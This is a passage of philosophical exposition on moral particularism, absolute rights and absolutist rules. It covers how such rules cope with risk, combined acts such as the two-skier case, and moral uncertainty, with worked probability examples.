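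Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge similarly argue in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) that a principle can govern how a reason varies. Kant, for example, arguably thought that an act's making someone happy counts in its favour only if the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law. Dancy has replied that if reasons vary, any true principles would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what makes the principles true. If goodness simply were pleasure without malice, it would be no accident that malicious pleasures are never good.

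Dancy also asks how anyone could know that a feature counts the same way everywhere. Ross thought that once we see that a promise matters in one case, we can immediately tell that promises always matter. According to Dancy, the standard defence is that a feature matters in a case if it would decide the issue when nothing else relevant was present. He replies that any feature would pass this test. He compares the test to judging a footballer's contribution to a win by asking what would have happened if the player had been alone on the field. This is a fair challenge to Ross's confidence, but it shows only that we may not know whether a principle holds in every case.

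### Reasons that are on by default

The American philosophers Mark Lance and Margaret Little, who are sympathetic to particularism, take seriously the worry that if anything can matter in the right context, killing has no closer connection with wrongness than the colour of someone's shoelaces. Dancy answers that some reasons, which he calls default reasons, "arrive switched on", though circumstances can switch them off, while others count only if something switches them on. Pain, for example, counts against an act unless something prevents it from counting. The burden of explanation therefore falls, rightly, on an interrogator who claims that his prisoner's agony is no reason to stop, and not on someone who tells him to stop because of it.

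McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that the distinction collapses. If a default reason is one that needs no enabling condition, there are no default reasons, because you can have a reason to do something only if you are able to do it. The problem seems to remain even if Dancy sets aside conditions that apply to every reason. Suppose pain always counts against an act except when it is a deserved punishment or part of an athletic achievement. We can say that pain is switched on as a reason unless one of these exceptions holds, or that it needs an enabling condition, namely that neither holds. The two descriptions seem equivalent.

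They propose a more modest reading, on which a default reason is one that people can take for granted in conversation because everyone knows it usually counts. They imagine a species with shells so hard that its members rarely feel pain except in sport. Those creatures would probably not assume that causing pain counts against an act.

On this reading, default status depends on what people can assume about their audience. That may explain why nobody asks what is wrong with causing pain, but not why pain matters more than shoelaces. In a society whose rulers had persuaded everyone that prisoners' pain is unimportant, their pain would no longer be a default reason, though it would count against torture as much as ever. McKeever and Ridge's own, simpler explanation is that pain can be a reason in itself and the colour of a shoelace can't.

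### Murder and torture without a rule

Suppose a man kills his elderly neighbour for her savings. A generalist might reason that this was murder, that murder is wrong, and that the man therefore acted wrongly. Dancy doesn't think we need the middle step. When someone says "that is stealing, and therefore you shouldn't do it", Dancy takes the speaker to be giving the reason the act is wrong, without relying on an unstated principle. A particularist can similarly say that the man acted wrongly because he killed a woman who wanted to live, and did it for money.

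A particularist could consider every murder ever committed and judge each one wrong. It would then be true that all of them were wrong, but this would only summarise her verdicts. She could do the same with torture, perhaps pointing to the prisoner's pain and helplessness in one case and to the fact that the prisoner knew nothing in another. These verdicts would not commit her to an absolute right, because she would have made no claim about cases that have never happened.

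That is also why it doesn't give her an absolute wrong, which would have to cover imaginary cases such as the man in the cave. If she thinks, as some particularists do, that there are no true moral principles at all, she can't also believe that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally, because that is itself a moral principle. Dancy is more cautious and allows that some reasons may never vary, as long as moral thought doesn't depend on them. On his view, she could believe that torturing a child for fun is wrong in every possible case. But she would have to explain how she knows this, since she thinks that how a feature counts in one case doesn't guarantee how it counts in the next.

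Particularists can accept two uninteresting kinds of exceptionless claim. The first is true by definition, such as the claim that murder is always wrong if "murder" means wrongful killing. The second follows from an assumption that most particularists share with their opponents, that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. Any act exactly like the neighbour's murder in every non-moral respect would therefore also be wrong. Stating this claim in full would mean including every detail of the murder, even the weather and the colour of the curtains. Both sides generally agree that the result is not a moral principle, because most of those details have nothing to do with why the act was wrong.

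Dancy has a more direct objection to absolute principles. If one of them forbids an act and another requires it, one of them must be false. He concludes that a morality made up entirely of absolute principles can't make sense of real moral conflict, in which there are reasons on both sides. But this objection doesn't affect someone who believes in one absolute prohibition and treats every other duty as pro tanto. She can say that Abrams has a strong reason to save the city and still must not torture his mother.

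### Does cruelty always count against an act?

Perhaps reasons seem to vary only because particularists leave too much out when they describe acts. Lying isn't wrong in poker, but dishonesty may always be a fault. Philosophers call concepts such as dishonesty, cruelty and courage "thick" because they seem to both describe and evaluate an act. Roger Crisp, whose argument Cullity and Holton discuss, thinks the ultimate reasons for and against acts involve thick concepts, and that these reasons don't vary.

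Dancy disagrees. He thinks that wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow might be considerate, but that this gives nobody a reason to do it. He also thinks a cruel response may sometimes be exactly the right one. The first example is persuasive, but the second claim needs a concrete case. Suppose a teacher humiliates a bully in front of the class and the bullying stops. Dancy could say that the situation required cruelty, but it is just as natural to say that the teacher was harsh rather than cruel, or that she was cruel and the good result outweighed it.

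Rebecca Stangl takes a middle position, which McKeever and Ridge describe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She thinks a virtue can count for or against an act. A merciful act, for example, can be worse for being merciful if the mercy makes it badly unjust. But a vice always counts against an act, because each virtue has a target and a vice is a tendency to miss such targets. This would explain why the torturer's brow is a better example for Dancy than cruelty is.

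Part of the disagreement is about what "cruel" means. If it means causing suffering without justification, cruelty always counts against an act, but this is as uninformative as the claim that wrongful killing is always wrong. If it means being indifferent to someone's suffering or enjoying it, the claim is more interesting. Even so, it is only a contributory principle. The cruelty of torture would always count against it, but an interrogator might still be justified in being cruel if he could save a city that way.

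### Rules with exceptions that nobody can list

Several philosophers have tried to keep moral rules while agreeing with Dancy that we can't list all the exceptions. Lance and Little propose that moral rules are defeasible generalisations, which hold in certain privileged conditions. According to McKeever and Ridge, one of their examples is lying in Diplomacy, a board game in which the players deceive one another. Lying isn't wrong in the game, but to understand why, we have to know that the players agreed to play in ordinary circumstances, where lying does count against an act. We can understand why lying is wrong in ordinary life without knowing about Diplomacy.

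The privileged conditions needn't be the most common ones. Fish eggs normally turn into fish, though the great majority never do. Similarly, Lance and Little think that killing counts against an act unless something is already morally wrong. This fits self-defence, because the defender kills only in response to an attack. The rule could hold even during a war in which most killings were justified. It is harder to apply to the explorers in the cave, because nobody has done anything wrong and it isn't clear whether conditions there are privileged.

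Tsu (2009) argues in *How the Ceteris Paribus Principles of Morality Lie* that moral principles are not plausibly true when we interpret them in this way. McKeever and Ridge object that anything that is ever a reason reliably counts as one under some set of conditions. Lance and Little therefore have to explain what makes one set privileged, or their account will apply to trivial considerations, such as those about shoelaces, as well as to killing.

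Holton's proposal is more precise. In a valid argument, adding a premise can never undermine the conclusion. But if we argue that an act is a killing and is therefore wrong, and then learn that it was in self-defence, the conclusion no longer seems to follow. Holton solves this by adding a clause, "that's it":

1. This is a killing.
2. If something is a killing, and that's it, you shouldn't do it.
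3. That's it.
4. Therefore, you shouldn't do this.

"That's it" means that no other true principle, together with the facts, supersedes the ones in the argument. If the killing is in self-defence, premise 3 is false, and a different argument applies, whose principle is that killing in self-defence is permissible if that's it. Holton suggests that every correct moral verdict follows from some true principle in this way, although no finite set of principles yields them all. He compares this to arithmetic, where Kurt Gödel showed that no finite set of axioms is enough to prove every truth.

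Holton argues that people can dispute the clause, and often do when they complain that an argument has left something out, so it does not protect every rule from counterexamples. He admits that we can never be certain it is true. This makes his principles better for justifying a verdict than for reaching one, because most of reaching a verdict is working out that nothing else matters.

Holton's view that every true moral principle needs the clause also conflicts with belief in absolute wrongs. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally would regard the clause as unnecessary in that rule, since nothing could supersede the rule.

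Thakral, in *Moral Principles as Generics*, allows more variety. He compares "stealing is wrong" to sentences such as "tigers are striped" and "ducks lay eggs", which linguists call generics. A generic can be true despite many exceptions (only female ducks lay eggs), and we can't tell from the sentence how many there are. Thakral therefore advises caution in inferring from "stealing is wrong" that a particular theft is wrong. But some generics, such as "bishops move diagonally" in chess, seem to have no exceptions, and he doubts that anyone could find a realistic case in which torturing babies is right. His view is compatible with absolute wrongs, though we can't tell from the words "it is wrong to murder" whether murder is one of them.

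McKeever and Ridge defend principles more strongly. They argue that a person with practical wisdom, who reliably makes correct judgments even in situations unlike any she has met, could do this only if morality has a pattern. In this pattern, a limited number of considerations can be reasons, and a limited number of conditions can enable or defeat them. Exceptionless principles could then describe the pattern, including all the variation Dancy emphasizes. Critics reply that this exaggerates the reliability of even wise people, whose judgment may fail in a completely new situation.

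If McKeever and Ridge are right, there are exceptionless moral principles, but the ban on killing innocent people may not be one of them. The true principle might be that killing an innocent person is wrong except in certain circumstances, which might include those of the explorers in the cave.

### Would particularists be unpredictable?

Even if particularism is true, it might be bad for people to live by it. Brad Hooker argues that people can cooperate only if they can predict what others will do, and that principles make people more predictable. Dancy answers that people can judge case by case and still be predictable. Even without knowing which principles our friends hold, most of us can predict that they won't murder anyone. Hooker's argument is stronger when people are under pressure or strangers have to trust one another, but weaker for principles with complicated exceptions, because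 applying them also takes a lot of judgment.

A more serious worry is special pleading. Some people accept that an act would be wrong for anyone else, then excuse themselves by citing some unusual feature of their own situation. Particularists can hardly object to the search for unusual features, because they believe any detail might matter. Dancy thinks the only real remedy is to look again, as hard as one can, at whether one's own case is so different. He points out that people can misuse principles too, and that holding firmly to a mistaken principle makes matters worse.

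McKeever and Ridge think that telling people to look harder is unrealistic, and they seem right. A police officer who has persuaded himself that his prisoner is the exception will use the same biased judgment when he looks again. If he had adopted a rule against torture years earlier, when he had nothing to gain from an exception, he could check that judgment against it. They also offer some evidence, reporting that rules have often done better than expert judgment in research on other fields.

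But a particularist can accept this without giving up particularism, because what makes an act wrong is a separate question from how people should decide what to do. McKeever and Ridge note that someone could consistently be a particularist about the first question and recommend principles for the second, though they know of nobody who has. Such a person could support an exceptionless law against torture.

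### Would particularism make every right absolute?

Shafer-Landau argues that if particularism is true and there are any moral rights, all of them are absolute, even though particularism seems to suit someone who denies that any right is absolute. The pro tanto and infringement accounts both begin with rights we can describe in general terms, such as an owner's right to her cabin, and assume that the same features matter from one case to the next. He thinks particularists deny this, so neither account can be true if particularism is.

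His own specificationism would have to change too, since it usually starts with a general right and adds exceptions. It would instead need an enormous number of very specific rights, each held by a named person, to a definite thing, at a particular time, and in circumstances described in detail. For example, the cabin's owner might have a right that a certain thief stay out on a certain afternoon. If she has such a right, it settles what the thief may do, and nothing can override it.

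Even if this is correct, it threatens the denial of absolute rights less than it seems to, because these rights belong to Gewirth's level of individual absolutism, whereas people who say that every right has limits are talking about general rights. On Shafer-Landau's argument, there would be no general rights.

The argument also relies on the assumption that a specific right must be absolute. But holism, the claim that a feature may count differently in another case, doesn't imply that nothing can outweigh the feature in this one. Dancy insists that reasons can conflict within a single case, and he criticises absolute principles for leaving this out. A particularist can therefore say that during this blizzard, this owner has a right that this hiker stay out, and that the hiker's need to survive outweighs it. Her right would be as specific as Shafer-Landau requires but not absolute.

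A particularist who accepts default reasons could keep general rights in a loose sense. The fact that a cabin belongs to someone would normally be a reason for others to stay out, without any need for explanation. In an emergency, something might outweigh this reason or cancel it. McKeever and Ridge's objections to default reasons make this reply less secure, but they don't affect the reply about the blizzard, which depends only on reasons in a single case.

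Brink offers another way to keep general rights. He thinks they support hedged generalisations, such as that freedom of speech should prevail, other things being equal. Science also uses hedged generalisations. For example, water boils at 100 degrees Celsius, but only if it is pure and the air pressure is normal, so it boils at a lower temperature in Denver than in San Diego. We need an independent account of which conditions interfere and why, or we could invent an excuse each time the generalisation fails. If we can give one, a general right can be useful even though nobody can list everything that might defeat it.

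This weakens Shafer-Landau's argument, because it shows that rights can be general even if we can't specify them completely. But a particularist can't simply adopt Brink's view, because Brink is a generalist. He thinks a right always contributes in the same way when its enabling conditions hold, and he needs the hedge mostly for cases in which something else defeats the right. A particularist would also need the hedge for cases in which the right counts for nothing, or even counts against respecting it, and would have to explain what makes those cases different.

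If Shafer-Landau is right, the murdered neighbour had an absolute right not to be killed by that man, on that night, for her savings. The woman who says that every right has limits could accept this and still believe that the general right to life has exceptions. But she couldn't use the neighbour's right to show that murder is always wrong, because that right protected only one person on one occasion.

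## Following an absolute rule when the facts are uncertain

Someone can be certain that killing an innocent person is always wrong and still not know whether the man in front of her is innocent. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that absolute rules face serious problems in such cases.

In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save them only by shooting him dead. He may be trying to kill them, or he may not know they are there. You believe that you should shoot a man who is deliberately killing others, but that you must never kill someone who is dangerous through no fault of his own.

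"Innocent" here means blameless. If the rule instead protects only harmless people, you may shoot the skier whatever he knows, just as the tenant may shoot a psychotic attacker. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, notes that many absolutists would say this, so he prefers the example of a criminal court. Anscombe's ban on knowingly punishing the innocent raises the same problem, because no court is completely sure that a defendant is guilty.

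### How much risk is too much?

Suppose the rule forbids any act that has any chance of killing an innocent person. Then you must let the skier go, but you also can't drive a friend to the airport, because you might hit a pedestrian. An absolute duty to keep promises would forbid even more, because, as Huemer notes, almost anything you do might break a promise you have forgotten making.

Limiting the rule to intentional killing would exempt drivers, who don't intend to hit anyone, but not you, because you intend to kill the skier and are unsure only whether he is innocent. You could reply that you intend to kill a skier and don't care whether he is innocent. But a pilot who bombs a city to frighten its government could say the same about the residents, and defenders of the rule want to condemn him.

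If the rule applies only when you are certain that the skier is innocent, it will almost never apply. A judge who thought a defendant 99% likely to be innocent could still convict him if enough good would come of it.

The obvious compromise is to limit the risk, for example by letting you shoot only if you are at least 95% confident that the skier is guilty.

### The second skier

Now suppose that a second skier, on another slope, is about to kill ten other people. You are 96% confident that each skier is guilty, and the guilt of one is independent of the guilt of the other. You may shoot either one alone, because the chance of killing an innocent person is 4%, below your limit of 5%. But you may not shoot both, because the chance of killing at least one innocent person is then 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or about 8%.

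Sometimes two acts are permissible separately but wrong together. Huemer imagines a bomb that you can defuse by cutting either the red or the blue wire, but it explodes if you cut both. Cutting one wire changes what happens when you cut the other. Shooting the first skier changes nothing about the second, so it is hard to see how two permissible shots could be wrong together.

A stricter limit only delays the problem until there are more cases. If a country's courts convict 1,000 people, each of whom is 99% likely to be guilty, about ten of them will probably be innocent. The chance that all 1,000 are guilty is roughly 1 in 23,000. A limit on the total risk would therefore forbid almost any system of criminal justice.

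Perhaps each person has an allowance of risk, and shooting the first skier uses most of yours. Huemer points out that a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent might then need to be 99% sure of the next defendant's guilt, while a new jury could convict him at 95%. Whether the defendant went to prison would depend on what the jurors had done in other trials.

Patrick Hawley proposed first ruling out any option whose total risk is too high and then choosing the best of the rest. On this proposal, you would shoot one skier and let the other kill ten people. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, replies that this procedure can rule out every option. He imagines a doctor who must treat thirty patients, each 90% likely to need drug A and 10% likely to need drug B. The wrong drug is harmful. If the doctor gives everyone drug A, she is about 96% likely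 to harm somebody, which exceeds even a limit of 95%. She also may not give anyone drug B, because it is more dangerous for every patient. The procedure therefore rules out every treatment, although she should obviously give everyone drug A.

### One limit for each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch answered Jackson and Smith in 2008 by denying that the total risk matters. Lee-Stronach explains that their answer is for people who think killing is wrong because it violates an individual's right. Each skier can object only to the 4% risk that you wrong him, and no further person made up of both skiers can object to a risk of 8%. You may therefore shoot both, whether you use one bullet or two.

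This also fits what most people think about courts. Every defendant is entitled to strong evidence in his own case, but not to a system that never makes a mistake about anyone.

The problem returns when one person faces several risks. Lee-Stronach describes a patient with three life-threatening conditions, each of which needs a different drug. If each drug has an independent 4% chance of harming her, a doctor who prescribes all three stays within a 5% limit on each. Yet the chance that at least one drug will harm her is about 11.5%, and here a single person can object to the total risk.

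Huemer has a more serious objection. Joe is a soldier in a just war, and each of three tactics would end the war and save many times more lives than it took. The limit is 10%.

| Tactic | Chance of killing innocent people | Greatest risk to any one innocent person | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother | 10.1% chance of killing one | 10.1% | No |
| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all civilians or all combatants | 10% chance of killing 500 | 10% | Yes |
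| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer | Certain to kill a million | 10% | Yes |

It would be absurd to tell Joe that he may destroy a city but may not shoot the leader's brother. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch could reply that Joe knows the people in the cities are innocent and is unsure only which of them will die. If the limit covers only doubts about whether a victim is innocent, it gives him no permission to destroy a city, because he knows his victims will be innocent whichever city the computer picks.

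This reply doesn't cover the building case, where Joe's doubts really are about innocence. He would still have to prefer a 10% chance of killing 500 innocent people to a 10.1% chance of killing one. Any sharp limit that ignores the number of victims will have this result in some cases.

### Deriving a limit from dominance

Critics also ask why the limit should be 95% rather than 94% or 99%, much as they ask why a threshold deontologist would kill to save 1,000 people but not 900. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive a limit from a principle of rational choice.

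The principle uses a relation called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives you at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Suppose you can choose one of two tickets before a coin toss. The first pays $1 for heads and the second pays $2 for tails. The second ticket isn't better in every case, because it pays nothing for heads. But both tickets give you a 50% chance of at least $1, and only the second gives you any chance of $2, so there seems to be no reason to choose the first.

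Tarsney applies this to a promise. You have tickets to a game this afternoon, but you vaguely remember promising to help your friend Petunia paint her house, and you can't reach her to ask. An absolutist thinks keeping a promise matters more than any amount of enjoyment. Tarsney represents this by giving a kept promise a value of plus infinity and a broken one minus infinity. If you made no promise, going to the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Let p be the probability that you promised.

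| Value | Chance of doing at least this well by painting | Chance of doing at least this well by going to the game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 − p |
| 20 | p | 1 − p |
| Plus infinity | p | 0 |

In the first and last rows, painting is always at least as good as the game. In the middle row, this is true only if p, the probability that you promised, is at least as large as 1 − p, which means at least 0.5. In that case, painting dominates and you ought to help Petunia. If p is lower, dominance doesn't rule out the game.

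The limit changes if you are unsure how much you will enjoy the game. Suppose there is a one in three chance that your team will lose, making the game worth −10. The chance that the game is worth at least 20 is then only two-thirds of 1 − p, and painting dominates once p reaches 0.4.

Dominance also avoids a problem with multiplying values by probabilities. If breaking a promise has a value of minus infinity, then any act with the slightest chance of breaking one has an expected value of minus infinity, and almost everything you could do is equally terrible. Tarsney only compares probabilities, so a tiny risk doesn't become infinitely bad.

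A limit of 50% may be reasonable for promises, but it is much too lax for punishment or killing. It would allow a judge to punish a defendant who was 49% likely to be innocent. Tarsney acknowledges this and says that dominance sets only a minimum and that absolutists can add stricter requirements. But the limit most people want for killing is one of those stricter requirements, so absolutists still need a reason for choosing 95%.

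The derivation also depends on treating a kept promise as infinitely good. Suppose instead that keeping it is just what you had to do, so that painting is worth 5 whether or not you promised. Painting then can't dominate unless you are certain that you promised, because it has no chance of being worth 20. That seems closer to how we think about killing, since we don't consider it especially good to refrain from shooting an innocent skier. Tarsney reports that someone who is uncertain enough about the overall value of her options doesn't need the assumption of infinite goodness, and that the limit could then be close to zero. But the simple argument needs that assumption to give a precise limit, and many absolutists would reject it.

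### One choice or two?

Tarsney also answers the problem of combined acts. Absolutists already refuse to add up wrongs across different choices. For example, they think you shouldn't tell a lie now even if it is the only way to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. He concludes that they should also assess risks one choice at a time. On this view, shooting both skiers has no separate moral status, so you may shoot both because you may shoot each of them.

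Jackson and Smith anticipated something like this and asked what happens if you can hit both skiers with a single bullet, which looks like one act with an 8% risk. Tarsney replies that you are still making two choices, because you could have spared either skier. He compares the case to a machine with four buttons. One sends your friend a white lie about his haircut, another steals $1,000 from a large corporation and gives it to charity, a third does both, and the last does neither. You press only one button, but you have to decide both whether to lie and whether to steal.

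The answer fails if you must either hit both skiers with one bullet or let both go. You then have one choice with an 8% risk of wrongly killing someone, so you must let twenty people die. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive, because you could have shot both skiers if you had also been able to shoot just one. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch don't have this problem, since each skier's risk of being wrongly killed is 4% whether you shoot them separately or together.

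According to Tarsney, any absolutist who permits some risk has to accept a result of this kind somewhere. He argues for this with a series of small steps:

1. One person may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others.
2. So a thousand people, acting separately, may each do this with different victims and different groups of ten.
3. So one person may do it a thousand times in her life.
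4. So she may do it a thousand times at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
5. So she may press a master button that has the same effect as all the others.
6. So she may press the master button even if there are no other buttons.
7. So she may press it even if she knows that exactly ten of the thousand targets are innocent.
8. So she may press it even if she knows the names of those ten.

The argument's conclusion is that she may knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, so absolutism is false. Tarsney thinks absolutists should reject step 6, because pressing the master button is a single choice when there are no other buttons.

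They might do better to reject step 8. A judge can keep sentencing people while knowing that about one in a hundred of them is innocent, but she has to free a particular prisoner once she learns that he is innocent. Tarsney objects that the person with the master button could then follow the rule by avoiding learning any names. An absolutist can reply that the person has a duty to find out what she can. It is still uncomfortable that learning ten names matters so much when it doesn't change how many people die. But Aboodi, Borer and Enoch would stop here too, because the risk to those ten people is no longer 1%.

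### Putting one value first

Lee-Stronach believes that absolutists face difficulties partly because their critics represent absolute priority with infinite numbers. He imagines an official who must decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars, and who thinks that no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a pedestrian's death. If a death has a value of minus infinity, the current limit and the higher one come out equally bad, because both carry some risk of killing a pedestrian.

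Instead, she can give each option one score for safety and another for satisfaction, and compare them on satisfaction only if they tie on safety. Suppose raising the limit has a 5% chance of an outcome that scores −1,000 for safety, while keeping it has a 5% chance of one that scores −2. The expected safety scores are −50 and −0.1, so she should keep the limit.

But exact ties are rare, so the slightest difference in safety would nearly always decide the choice. Lee-Stronach therefore lets the official ignore a possibility if it is far less likely than some alternative, for example if the odds against it are 99 to 1. The right cut-off is whichever would work best as a general policy, given how much time and information she has. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) calls this kind of strategy "discounting" and includes the absolutist's difficulty with risk among the problems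 it solves.

We can try the method on the two skiers. A cut-off of 19 to 1 corresponds to 95% confidence.

| Possibility | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both skiers are guilty | 92.16% |
| Only the first is innocent | 3.84% |
| Only the second is innocent | 3.84% |
| Both are innocent | 0.16% |

It is 24 times as likely that both skiers are guilty as that only the first is innocent, so you may ignore the second row. You may ignore the third and fourth rows for similar reasons, and so you may shoot both skiers. But if you combine the last three rows into one possibility, that at least one skier is innocent, its probability is 7.84%. This is about a twelfth of the probability that both are guilty, and too high to ignore.

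Lee-Stronach recognises that the answer can depend on how we divide up the possibilities, and thinks our moral theory has to tell us how to divide them. We should list people separately if we care about the risk to particular people, and group them if we care about the chance that somebody will be harmed. For killing, listing people separately seems right, for the reason that Aboodi, Borer and Enoch gave. But if you listed a thousand skiers separately, each 96% likely to be guilty, you would have to treat them all as guilty while being practically certain that some were not.

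### Capping the value of saving lives

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, later argued that Jackson and Smith's objection succeeds against only one kind of absolutism, which forbids an act because of what it is, whatever the alternatives. He had earlier given the example of someone forced to play Russian roulette on another person with either five bullets or six. A rule that forbids both options gives no reason to choose five, although five would leave the victim a chance of survival. Absolutists can avoid this problem by comparing how wrong the options are.

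The belief that murder is always wrong looks like the kind of absolutism he gives up. Its defender could say that both options are wrong but one is worse. She would then have to accept, as Nagel did, that a person can have no permissible option.

One of the theories Lee-Stronach defends limits how much good results can be worth when achieving them requires doing wrong. He thinks the value of doing good can depend on how one does it. Making a whole society happy, for example, is worth much less if you had to torture a child to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with numbers. If killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000, and saving lives can never be worth more than 100, then saving any number of lives could not justify killing someone who is certainly innocent. But saving enough lives could justify a risk of up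 to 10% of killing an innocent person.

This approach neatly combines an absolute ban with tolerance for small risks, but it doesn't solve the problem of combined acts. If there is a ceiling, each additional life must eventually add less value. Suppose that saving ten people is worth 50 and saving twenty is worth 75. Shooting one skier carries an expected loss of 40, which is 4% of 1,000, so the net value is 10. Shooting both carries an expected loss of 80, so the net value is −5. The approach therefore implies that you should shoot one skier and let the other kill ten people, because saving them would add only half as much value as saving the first ten. Lee-Stronach says in his earlier work that this approach needs a principled account of whether to judge acts singly or in sequence.

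### Giving every reason a finite weight

Huemer's simpler conclusion is that no moral reason has absolute priority over the others. If every reason has a finite weight, we can multiply its weight by the probability that it applies. Suppose that killing an innocent person is as bad as losing 200 lives. Shooting one skier then has an expected loss of 8 lives and saves 10, and shooting both has an expected loss of 16 and saves 20. The verdict is the same whether one bullet is fired or two. These numbers also produce the 95% limit, since 5% of 200 lives is 10.

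The drawback is that Huemer's view allows you to shoot a skier you know to be innocent if more than 200 lives are at stake. His view is therefore a form of threshold deontology, and he also has to explain why the weight is 200 rather than 300. Its remaining advantage is that it avoids the problem of combined acts.

That is a significant advantage, and some deontologists acknowledge it. In *Duty and Doubt*, a deontologist grants that consequentialism fits standard decision theory very well, while deontologists have no systematic account of how to act under uncertainty. But the advantage isn't decisive. Huemer says it is unclear what evidence supports absolutism over a moderate view like his own. An absolutist would point to her conviction that dismembering a baby is wrong no matter what it would prevent. Huemer relies on the same kind of evidence when he says that Joe shouldn't destroy a city.

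### Is a rule with a limit still absolute?

A rule can have no exceptions and still leave people unsure what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what someone ought to do given the facts from what she ought to do given her evidence, using another example of Jackson's. Jill is a doctor whose patient has a skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which. She ought to prescribe the cure given the facts, but drug A given her evidence, although she knows that drug A isn't the best drug.

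In the same way, it can be true without exception that killing an innocent person is wrong given the facts. If the skier turns out to have known nothing about the people below, shooting him was wrong in this sense, even though you had excellent evidence and nobody should blame you. The 95% limit is about what you should do given your evidence, so it is not an exception to the rule.

The limit may or may not be absolute. If it is fixed at 95%, you must not shoot a man who is 94% likely to be guilty, even to save a million people. A fixed limit differs from Moore's threshold, which enough lives can always reach. If the limit falls as more lives are at stake, as it does with Huemer's weights, the rule is not absolute. On the view with a ceiling, the limit falls at first but never below 90%, so an absolute ban remains for anyone who is more than 10% likely to be innocent. Many people will find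 a fixed limit hard to accept when a million lives are at stake, but they probably also reject absolute rules when all the facts are known.

Someone who believes that murder is always wrong also has to decide whether killing an innocent person through a reasonable mistake can be murder. If murder is intentionally killing a person who is in fact innocent, you murdered the skier, which few people would say. If it is intentionally killing someone you know, or ought to know, is innocent, you didn't. Under the second definition, the limit on risk helps determine what counts as murder, and the rule against murder has no exceptions.

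### Absolute rights and uncertain facts

Suppose the skier was innocent and had an absolute right not to be killed. Then you infringed that right by shooting him, and if the shooting was justified, the right wasn't absolute.

It is better to say that your evidence justified the shooting, although the facts didn't, than to say that your ignorance excuses you. You need no excuse, because a friend with the same evidence would have told you beforehand to shoot. The neighbours who broke open the locked box needed no excuse either. On this view, the skier's right can be absolute in the sense that no facts could ever justify infringing it.

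Another answer is to narrow the right, so that people have a right only against being killed by someone who lacks strong evidence of their guilt. Then you would not have infringed any right. But an innocent man is dead, and you surely owe his family more than the sympathy any stranger would feel. A specificationist would have to explain why you owe them this without appealing to an infringed right, as she does when the hiker has to pay for the furniture.

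People might also have a right not to be put at risk. A right not to face any risk of death would forbid driving, and a right not to face a risk above some limit raises the same problem as the case of the patient with three drugs. Lee-Stronach reports that such problems led Thomson and Dennis McKerlie to deny that we have rights against others' imposing risks on us. Yet someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man seems to wrong him even if the gun doesn't fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that deontologists may count reckless acts like this as violations of rights even when they cause no harm.

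Giving up absolute rights doesn't make any of this easier for someone who keeps an absolute rule, and it may deprive her of the best reply about combined acts. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch can consider each skier separately because each has his own right. Suppose someone thinks it is always wrong to torture an animal for amusement, but that animals have no rights. A fisherman enjoys pulling the legs off crabs and prawns, and the evidence suggests an independent 4% chance for each species that it can feel pain. If the limit is 5%, he may torment either species, but if he torments both, the chance that he is torturing an animal is about 8%. She can't reply that each animal has its own right against him, because she thinks animals have none. She could follow Tarsney and assess each of his choices separately, but that wouldn't help if he tipped a mixed bucket of crabs and prawns onto a fire, because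 that is a single choice.

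## Acting when unsure whether a rule is absolute

Janik can stop a bomb only by killing an innocent bystander. He may know every relevant fact and still not know what to do, because he is unsure whether killing an innocent person is always wrong. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) recommend treating moral doubts much as people treat doubts about facts. A sensible driver slows down at a blind corner even if there is probably nobody in the road, because hitting someone would be much worse than arriving late.

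Their rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness, according to a moral theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. To apply the rule, a person takes each act, multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by their credence in that theory (how confident they are that it is true), and adds the results. They then choose the act with the highest total.

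### A breaking point that Janik doesn't believe in

Suppose Janik has a 10% credence in absolutism, here meaning the view that killing an innocent person is always wrong. On that view, he rates killing the bystander at −1,000, however many people it would save. He has a 90% credence in a view that counts only lives. If the bomb threatens N people, killing the bystander saves N lives and costs one, so its rating on the life-counting view is N − 1. Doing nothing rates 0 on both views. The expected choiceworthiness of killing her is:

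0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × (N − 1) = 0.9N − 100.9

This comes to −0.1 if the bomb threatens 112 people and 0.8 if it threatens 113. Janik should therefore kill the bystander only if doing so would save at least 113 people.

He acts as if there were a threshold at 113 lives, but he doesn't believe in one. If absolutism is true, he may not kill her, no matter how many people it would save. If the life-counting view is true, he should kill her to save two. The number 113 depends on how confident he is in each view.

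| Credence in absolutism | Fewest people Janik must save for killing to come out better |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12 |
| 10% | 113 |
| 50% | 1,002 |
| 90% | 9,002 |
| 99% | 99,002 |

Ellis asked why one number of lives rather than another should be the boundary between right and wrong. Janik can explain his number, but the explanation has little to do with the bystander. If he reads a persuasive defence of absolutism and his credence in it rises to 50%, he should no longer kill her unless more than 1,001 lives are at stake. The last row should also worry absolutists, because by this rule, one who admits a 1% chance that the life-counting view is true should kill an innocent person to save 100,000.

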